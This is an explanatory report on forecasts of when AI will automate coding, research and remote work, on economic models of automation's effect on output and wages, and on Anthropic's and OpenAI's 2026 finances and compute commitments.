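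AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a much narrower milestone, the automation of coding at an AI company. It counts an automated coder as having arrived when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year instead of three.

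If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would not reach a working year of 2,000 hours by mid-2028. METR's highest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours in April 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take a little over ten more doublings, or about three and a half years, until late 2029. A median forecast of mid-2028 therefore implies that growth will accelerate, for instance because AI helps to develop better AI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people strongly disagree about this, and that there might be no finite time horizon long enough for an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

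In November the group forecast a more advanced milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Until then even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, but one uncertain figure is weak support for such a large revision. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

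| Forecast | Made in | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, as Portfolio reports | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
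| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a list of tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median | April 2026 | An AI company would give up its engineers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best human researchers without AI | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Drop-in remote worker | Plausible by 2027 |

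The AI Futures dates are compatible with the researchers' 2098, because a company could automate its own laboratory decades before machines can do every job more cheaply than people. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a closer guide to ordinary office tasks. Experienced workers rated AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in mid-2024 and over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed 88% to 97% of the time on most such tasks by 2030. But these rates are for work of minimally sufficient quality on separate tasks, which is still some way from doing a whole job.

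Economists expect employment to change much more slowly than AI's capabilities. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, 69 economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI completes years of research in days and can act as independently as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall only from about 62% to 59.3%.

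### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner reached his date for the drop-in remote worker by adding up the causes of progress. He counted in orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase. More physical compute gives a developer more processing to train with, and better algorithms get more out of the same processing. The two gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add:

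log₁₀(effective compute gain) = log₁₀(compute gain) + log₁₀(algorithmic gain)

He estimated that each had been contributing about half an order of magnitude a year. At that combined rate, effective compute would grow by about four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, in the four years from GPT-4 to 2027, though he allowed for a wide range. A similar gain separated GPT-2 (2019) from GPT-4 (2023), a jump he compared to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He therefore expected another jump of that size by 2027.

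His third cause was "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include training a model to follow instructions, letting it reason for longer and letting it use a computer. Unlike the first two causes, unhobbling has no agreed unit, so he could not add it to the sum. Yet he expected it to turn a chatbot into a remote worker. The arithmetic supports a forecast of a much better model, but the forecast of a remote worker depends on a judgement about how quickly developers will solve problems such as memory and learning on the job. That makes the second forecast hard to disprove, because a defender can always attribute a delay to slow unhobbling.

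The definition of the target also shifts. Aschenbrenner moved between systems as clever as graduates, systems that do an AI researcher's job, remote workers and AGI, as if they would all arrive at about the same time. TheAgentCompany gives a reason to doubt this, since its agents did better at software engineering than at routine administration. Comparing models to schoolchildren hides this unevenness, because a person who can pass graduate exams can nearly always do simple computer tasks, such as closing a welcome message.

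But he saw that the rapid growth couldn't last, because developers were increasing compute largely by spending more, and they can't keep multiplying spending by ten. He therefore thought that AGI was unusually likely this decade, and that progress would be much slower afterwards if it hadn't arrived.

At the end of 2026, his forecast has a year left, and his record is mixed. He was right that longer reasoning would matter, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model within months of his essay. Agents can now use computers and, by second-hand accounts of METR's results, finish software tasks that take people a week. Memory also turned out to be an obstacle, as Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

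The remote worker itself looks less likely to arrive on time. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index matched professionals on 15.8% of projects, and none of the six models that Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee. Agents still learn far less about a particular workplace than a new recruit does, one of the gaps he identified in 2024. An AI remote worker that can do software jobs is quite possible by the end of 2027, but one that can do all remote jobs would require much faster progress on office and design work than the tests have shown so far.

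### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known early forecast was far too optimistic. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

More recent forecasters have often been too cautious. *Forecasting AI Progress* resurveyed researchers in 2019 who had first answered in 2016, and found that their combined date for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Language models then improved so quickly that the next surveys gave earlier dates. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

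The panel's spring 2026 forecasts of METR's 80% horizon also soon looked too low. The median expert expected the longest horizon by the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These forecasts are about performance on tests, though, and a forecaster who underestimates that could still be right about when jobs will be automated.

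Some forecasts are too vague to score. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of conference attendees, who thought that machines could feasibly do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that this would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but nobody has a count of all paid tasks or of those a machine could do.

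Forecasters who follow AI closely have also reversed themselves. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would automate coding in 2027. By the end of the year, the group's new model put that date three to five years later than its old one had, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than the scenario. Eleven months later, the group again forecast 2027, this time for an even more advanced system. Swings this large suggest that a few months of data can move the dates by years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable.

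### Company leaders and their staff

Leaders of AI companies tend to predict faster progress than outside experts do. Most forecasts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were for much slower progress than the leaders had warned of. Predicting an early date helps a company raise money and recruit researchers, and makes enormous spending on compute look prudent. Aschenbrenner had an interest in an early date too, since he founded an investment firm focused on AGI. These interests are a reason to pay most attention to predictions that outsiders can check. But they don't make the predictions wrong, and company leaders also see unreleased models and internal results.

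Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A study by He and colleagues looked at a software firm that was unusually keen on AI, where AI was producing about 90% of pull requests by April 2026. If that firm is any guide, Amodei's prediction was months too early. His prediction was about the volume of code, which has grown much faster than the number of finished products.

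Employees of these companies largely share their leaders' expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that more than half of the company's staff think AI could handle at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers think the same about their own jobs. Anthropic's staff have a stake in the company's success, but their work also suits AI unusually well. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans. Both groups could therefore be right about their own jobs, and the staff could still be wrong to expect the same in other jobs.

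## Economic models of automating most work

Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, so a company that could do even a small part of their work more cheaply would become very rich. Economists' estimates of how much automation would raise world output run from about 1% over ten years to growth that becomes unlimited before 2060. The estimates differ mostly because of a few assumptions, especially about whether some essential work will always need people.

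### The wage bill

The total is easy to estimate:

wage bill = world GDP × labour's share of income

GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. If world GDP is roughly $115 trillion and workers receive a little over half of it, they earn about $60 trillion a year. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, gives the same figure, including $18 trillion in the United States. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Mechanize's estimate to show how much money is at stake. One per cent of world wages is about $600 billion a year, several times what any company yet earns from selling AI models.

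An AI agent without a body could do only part of this work. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) consider what would happen if AI took over half of what American workers are paid to do, their rough estimate of what a remote worker could do at a computer. Using Mechanize's figure, that work would be worth about $9 trillion a year.

A seller of AI labour also could not collect the whole $60 trillion. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The employer keeps the difference, but has to pass much of it on to customers if its competitors buy the same system. At an 80% discount, AI companies would receive $12 trillion for replacing all of the work.

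Competition would push the price lower still. If running the agent costs $2,000 in compute, a second developer can offer it for $8,000 and a third for $5,000, until the price is only slightly above the cost. A developer with no close rival could charge nearly as much as the employee's salary, which is one reason to want a lead. Employers might also buy far more of this work once it is cheap, so revenue could exceed today's wage bill, which is a poor guide to what any one company would earn.

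### Moving tasks from people to machines

Economists usually model automation task by task. Output depends on many tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. Jones and Tonetti write it like this:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

A firm uses a worker or a machine, depending on which costs less for the same result. Most of the gain from automating a task comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time, and a machine can check them for $3 each. The firm saves nothing at first. But if the machine's cost halves over the next few years while clerks get no faster, each invoice costs $1.50 to check instead of $3.

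Jones and Tonetti estimate that without any further automation after 1950, total factor productivity in American business would have grown at least 87% less by 2023. They also find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate how many tasks firms had automated, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap in annual improvement falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The historical evidence therefore supports their general argument better than any of their specific estimates.

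Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, used a task model to forecast the effect of AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

According to MIT Sloan, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would be able to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years, and that this would raise GDP by about 1%. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post that disputes his conclusion, gives the productivity gain as about 0.06% a year, or 0.6% over the decade. That implies an average saving of about 12% on those tasks, so an economy that spends $5 of every $100 on them would save 60 cents.

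Both numbers in the multiplication can be disputed. If AI could do 20% of tasks and save 35% on each, the gain would be 7% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and estimated a gain of that size, 0.7 percentage points a year.

A second objection is that the calculation counts only savings on existing work that AI can do profitably within ten years. It leaves out new products and discoveries that laboratories would not have made without AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* starts from Acemoglu's own list of four ways AI could raise productivity, of which taking over more tasks is only the first.

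Acemoglu's 5% estimate, first published in 2024, covers only tasks that AI can do profitably. It looks low now that AI can do many more tasks, but large gains on a task can disappear before they reach the customer, as they largely have in programming.

The more recent *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, sets out modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the years to 2030. Even the modest scenario, which adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, could have an effect several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

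### Bottleneck tasks

Multiplying a share by a saving works well for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on whether more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When it can't, the scarce task becomes a bottleneck, or weak link, as review has in programming. Suppose that output (Y) depends equally on two tasks, such as writing software (x₁) and deciding what to build (x₂):

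Y = 1 / (0.5/x₁ + 0.5/x₂)

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. The table shows what happens when AI increases the first task and the second stays the same. The last column assumes a competitive market, in which each task earns what it adds to output.

| Amount of the first task | Total output | First task's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
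| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

Even unlimited software only doubles output. The first doubling of software adds more than every later increase from ten upwards.

As the last column shows, when software becomes ten times as plentiful, the share of all income earned by the people and machines producing it falls from half to 9%. Those who decide what to build earn the other 91%, and because total income has also grown, their income more than triples. A developer that sells AI labour and automates one task very well may therefore raise the incomes of the people who do the next task, until it can automate that too.

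Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for what happens when some tasks become unlimited and the rest don't change:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of GDP before automation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the measure Demirer and colleagues used for code and human effort. The formula applies when σ is below one. The two-task example has s and σ both equal to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and to all cognitive work, which they take to be a third. The last row of this table extends their calculation to a higher elasticity:

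| Elasticity (σ) | Output with unlimited software | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% higher | 14% higher |
| 0.5 | 2% higher | 50% higher |
| 0.75 | 6% higher | 3.4 times as high |
| 0.9 | 20% higher | 38 times as high |

Their preferred elasticity is 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by only 18%, even with machines doing every remote job at no cost. This estimate covers the automation of remote work alone and assumes no improvement in robots or change in physical work. The gain grows enormously as the elasticity approaches one. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* also needs an estimate of this elasticity to calculate the gain.

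### How quickly the weak links might disappear

Jones and Tonetti's 18% applies to an economy in which the other two-thirds of work never changes. AI might instead help develop better robots and then take over physical work too. But growth would not become explosive until nearly all the weak links were automated. If machines did 95% of tasks without limit and people still had to do the remaining 5%, output would rise only about 3.6 times at an elasticity of 0.3. After that, it would grow only as fast as people improved at those remaining tasks.

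Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, draws on Jones's essay to argue that even very rapid progress in AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

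Jones and Tonetti also simulate what might happen over time. In their model, research produces better machines, which take over more tasks, including research itself, and this speeds up the next round. They run the simulation with two rates of improvement:

- If machines improve relative to people as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
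- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

No real economy can have infinite income, so the second result means that the model stops being useful at some point before then. That simulation is an extreme case, and it begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual American rate. The whole paper is marked preliminary, with a warning that its numbers may change.

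Weak links may slow the benefits of AI without slowing the harm. Jones points out that breaking one link can damage the whole chain. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system, even if that AI would add little to economic growth.

### When machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough compute, and that compute will keep growing without limit. To include physical work, he counts energy as part of compute and assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need.

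He divides work into bottleneck work and accessory work. Bottleneck work is essential for continued growth, and he suggests that it might include producing energy and food, moving goods and advancing science. Accessory work is anything that can stay at a fixed amount without holding back the rest of the economy or becoming enormously valuable, perhaps including crafts, live performance and fine dining.

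In this model, machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did some essential task, its output would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, so putting compute into that task would become more and more worthwhile. Some accessory work may stay with people, because they can already do enough of it and compute is more valuable elsewhere. Output then approaches:

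output = A × (compute + compute needed to replicate what people do)

A is the amount of output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, extra compute was of limited use without people to do the other tasks. In this equation, compute and human work are added together, so people still contribute to output, but the economy can now grow without them.

Once compute can replicate a worker, the wage can be no higher than the value of the compute that the worker saves. Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replicate one worker, and an economy has 1,000 workers and 10,000 units of compute. The workers' labour is worth another 10,000 units, so they receive half of all income. If compute grows to a million units, output rises about fiftyfold. Each worker still earns the value of 10 units, and labour's share of income falls to 1%. As compute keeps growing, the share approaches zero, and nearly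 all income goes to the owners of compute.

Restrepo shows that total wages must be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always separate from the rest of the economy and produce as they did before. If they would earn more that way, the economy with AGI would not be using their labour efficiently. He acknowledges that this argument fails if people and machines compete for something in limited supply. For example, a farming community might not be able to outbid a data centre for land.

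Drago and Laine are much more pessimistic about wages. They cite a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages plummet by default. They also quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who argues that AI could increase the supply of labour so much that capital or land becomes the scarce input, pushing pay below what people need to live. Both views are internally consistent and differ mainly over whether anything besides compute stays scarce.

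The transition could also be hard on some workers even if total wages end up higher. If compute limits automation, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, and total wages don't fall along the way. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, a discovery can suddenly cut the pay of everyone who does that task. Other workers would temporarily earn far more because researchers had not yet worked out how to automate their jobs.

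This long-run outcome may be far off. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and the human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown since, and an agent may need much less computing than a brain does for the same job. Still, knowing how to automate all human work would not be enough to replace billions of workers without the computing capacity to do it.

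Restrepo also considers what happens when AI can do science. Research then makes each unit of compute more productive, and the growth rate becomes:

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year. This would be extraordinarily fast, but it would not keep accelerating unless the growth of compute did too. The model doesn't explain what determines the growth of compute, so it cannot rule out the possibility that AI will speed that up as well.

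### Checking the work

If machines can carry out most tasks cheaply, checking what they have done may become the bottleneck. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model around two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as compute gets cheaper and data accumulates. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because it takes the time of people with the right experience. They sort work by these two costs:

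| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose a firm pays an expert $100 an hour to write a report that takes three hours, and an agent can write one for $5. If the expert can check the agent's version in an hour, the total is $105 and the firm saves $195. If a proper check takes four hours, the total is $405, more than the $300 the expert would charge to write the report. The firm can then have the expert write it, or accept the agent's version without checking it.

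Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms towards using AI work without checking it, because the firms keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm from mistakes. Measured economic output could then include a lot of work that doesn't do what anybody wanted. Using AI to check AI may not help, since the checker can miss the same errors as the first system.

The supply of human checkers could also shrink. People usually learn to judge work by doing the routine parts themselves, and firms automate those parts first. Experts who write down what they know may also be creating the training data for their replacements. The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI would fit this account, if AI is the cause.

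In their model, Catalini and colleagues expect the price of any measurable work to fall towards the cost of compute, even if people once needed years of training to do it. Profits would then go to those who can certify the result and take responsibility for it. A developer might have to insure its agents' work to earn much more than the cost of running them.

The idea fits what has happened to code review, but the formal model has drawn some suspicion. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Import AI 447*, enjoyed the ideas but found that parts of the paper, especially the economic theory, had "the distinct texture of AI-generated content", though he said there was no way to know. The paper's acknowledgements thank four chatbots. The basic argument about the cost of checking doesn't depend on the theory sections, and the programming examples are better evidence for it than the equations.

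### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure how many tasks AI does profitably and how much it saves on them, which should eventually show whether Acemoglu's estimate or Aghion and Bunel's was closer. They can also measure how long people take to check an agent's work, and whether that time is falling.

The elasticity of substitution is harder to settle. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour, and Demirer and colleagues' estimate for software is lower still. These estimates come from economies in which inputs changed by ordinary amounts, so they can't show what would happen if one input became a thousand times more plentiful and firms reorganised to take advantage of it. A company with unlimited remote workers might redesign its products to need less physical work, which would make the long-run elasticity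 higher than current estimates. It might also run into a bottleneck that nobody had noticed while remote workers were scarce.

Whether any essential task will always need people is almost entirely an assumption for now. Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything, one in which 3% of tasks always need people, and one in between. At the slower rate of improvement, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth statistics therefore can't show which version is right until far too late to help anyone investing today.

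People who expect faster growth mostly reject this assumption or the assumed speed of automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest Jones and Tonetti scenario it discusses. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for, and objects that they assume a fixed set of tasks. They do allow for new ways of doing old tasks, but leave products that need entirely new tasks for future research.

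Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* makes a different argument for faster growth. It takes decades to raise and train more human workers, but a company can add AI workers as fast as it can build and power computers. If part of their output goes into more computers, the workforce can grow very quickly. Epoch AI thinks economists overrate the effect of bottlenecks, though it advises only moderate confidence in any growth forecast. The argument is strong if AI can do nearly all the work of building and running computers. If people still have to do some essential part of it, such as wiring a data centre, that part becomes a weak link that limits growth.

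### The intelligence curse

If machines do most of the work, their owners will receive most of the income. Drago and Laine argue that everybody else would also lose political power. They call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have slow growth and widespread poverty. Governments build schools and courts partly because productive people pay more tax, and companies offer good pay partly because they need staff. A government funded by oil has less reason to invest in its people. If AI did the work, taxes on AI companies could fund governments in the same way, and ordinary people could no longer bargain by threatening to stop working. In Restrepo's model, half the population could stop working with no noticeable effect on the economy.

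Drago and Laine argue that parents who earn little cannot afford human teachers, even if they want them, and that a government that no longer needs educated workers has less incentive to fund schools. They are answering the common objection that people will still want human teachers for their children.

The strongest objection to their argument also comes from the history of oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. Voters there can insist on a share of the money even though the oil industry needs few of them as workers. Many of the countries likely to profit first from AI are also democracies, and their citizens could still vote after losing their jobs.

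Even some autocracies have shared their wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same ruler since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite researchers who argue that a credible threat of revolt led Oman's rulers to build a welfare state.

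Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway was before it found oil, and that surveillance and armed drones could make revolt hopeless. The second point is serious for autocracies. For democracies, their argument depends more on the claim that any country that taxed AI heavily to support its people would be at a disadvantage against international competitors. They do not estimate the size of that disadvantage.

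Restrepo suggests that governments pay everyone a dividend from the income that compute earns, or treat compute as partly public property. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner examine changes to how capital is taxed and owned, in case its share of income rises. Such policies would be easier to pass while most voters still have jobs and the bargaining power that comes with them. They might still be harder to carry out than Norway's, because AI companies can move some of their profits and data centres abroad, whereas an oil field cannot be moved.

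## What company accounts show about the money behind the race

Company accounts show what customers pay now and what developers have promised to spend. Anthropic brought in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and nearly covered its running costs. It has also signed contracts worth about $900 billion, almost all for compute, and can pay for them only if its revenue keeps growing fast. OpenAI brings in less, loses far more and has commitments of a similar size.

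### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and left several important figures blank, including third-quarter revenue and the total value of its contracts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied most of them in an amendment on 2 November. Anthropic amended the document again on 10 November.

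| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | $14.4 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | $66.3 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | $23.3 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the cost of running the business. The net result also includes interest and changes in the value of certain debts. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) minus the second-quarter figures.

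Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion. It made its first operating profit in the spring quarter of 2026, but made another loss in the summer. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the summer loss mainly to $5 billion spent on short-term compute, which costs much more than compute under Anthropic's long contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

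At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, equal to more than nine-tenths of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from figures like these that the company is already profitable, and adds that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

Anthropic then raised much more in the largest public offering ever. On 18 November it priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier, and sold 980 million of them for $81.3 billion. About $79.4 billion of that was for the company itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares opened on the Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion, and closed just above $97 (Stan,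 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They later fell below the $83 offer price for a time, but by early December they were 45% above it.

### Why the $80.7 billion loss was mostly a revaluation

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Some $72.4 billion of the loss came from convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments.

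Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 10 million shares. At $100 a share, the shares are worth as much as the loan. If the price rises to $500, the investor's claim is worth $5 billion. Accounting rules treat this claim as a debt, so the company records a loss of $4 billion without having paid anyone.

Anthropic had raised billions of dollars this way from backers such as Amazon and Google. Its valuation then rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. The charge grew with the valuation, from $1 billion in 2023 to $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was $693 million, less than 1% of its net loss.

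The charge still reflects a real cost to the other owners, because noteholders who swap their loans for shares get much more of the company than the same money would buy at the current price. But the charge has almost no effect on whether Anthropic can pay for its chips.

### Counting the compute commitments

Because Anthropic gave no total in October, journalists added up the deals it described. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives a total of $782 billion to $807 billion. MarketWatch and The New York Times published the higher figure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) compares MarketWatch's total with a much lower one from Reuters, which had seen a confidential draft of the prospectus in September.

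| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $265.6 billion | Anthropic's position at the end of June | Minimum purchases, excluding equipment leases |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, from the confidential draft | Expected spending over a decade |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, from the October filing | Named deals, including maximum amounts and estimates |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Signed purchase contracts and leases |
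| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

The Tom's Hardware sum includes two arrangements without a fixed price: $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips due between 2028 and 2031, and $20 billion for chips from AMD. Anthropic leaves such arrangements out of its own totals and estimates them separately at $150 billion to $175 billion. The other deals on the Tom's Hardware list come to about $637 billion, so Anthropic's November totals probably include more than $250 billion from contracts that it either had not described in October or signed later. Adding Anthropic's estimate for the unpriced arrangements to its latest total gives $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

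National Law Review also cites $320.0 billion from the 2 November amendment, but calls it total obligations in one place and purchase commitments in another. The $895.4 billion total is more clearly defined.

Anthropic could still avoid some of this spending. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is either subject to conditions, such as financing or regulatory approval, or covered by rights to end the contract. The other $682 billion or so is firmer. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, and can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaks the contract. By contrast, it can end its deal with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

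The payments also extend over nearly two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives $70.7 billion for the year to September 2027, $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest between 2031 and 2045. Before the share sale, Anthropic's reserves at the end of September were almost twice the first year's payments, but the later years will be harder to cover.

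### OpenAI's larger losses

OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so most of its figures come from people who have seen private documents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) summarises press reports of a presentation to investors on 10 November. The Wall Street Journal reported newer figures in December, and Hindustan Times (2026) also carried that report.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
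|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Cash and similar reserves | $132 billion | More than $130 billion, by its own account |
| Compute commitments to the end of the decade | $452 billion | About $750 billion |

Anthropic has promised to spend more in total than OpenAI, but half of that spending falls after 2030. Over the period that both totals cover, OpenAI has promised to spend about two-thirds more than Anthropic, and it has lower revenue. If OpenAI spread $750 billion evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, it would owe nearly $190 billion a year.

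OpenAI's revenue also seems to have stopped growing for a time. The Journal reported a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast for the quarter. This conflicts with an Axios report of 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which relied on unnamed sources.

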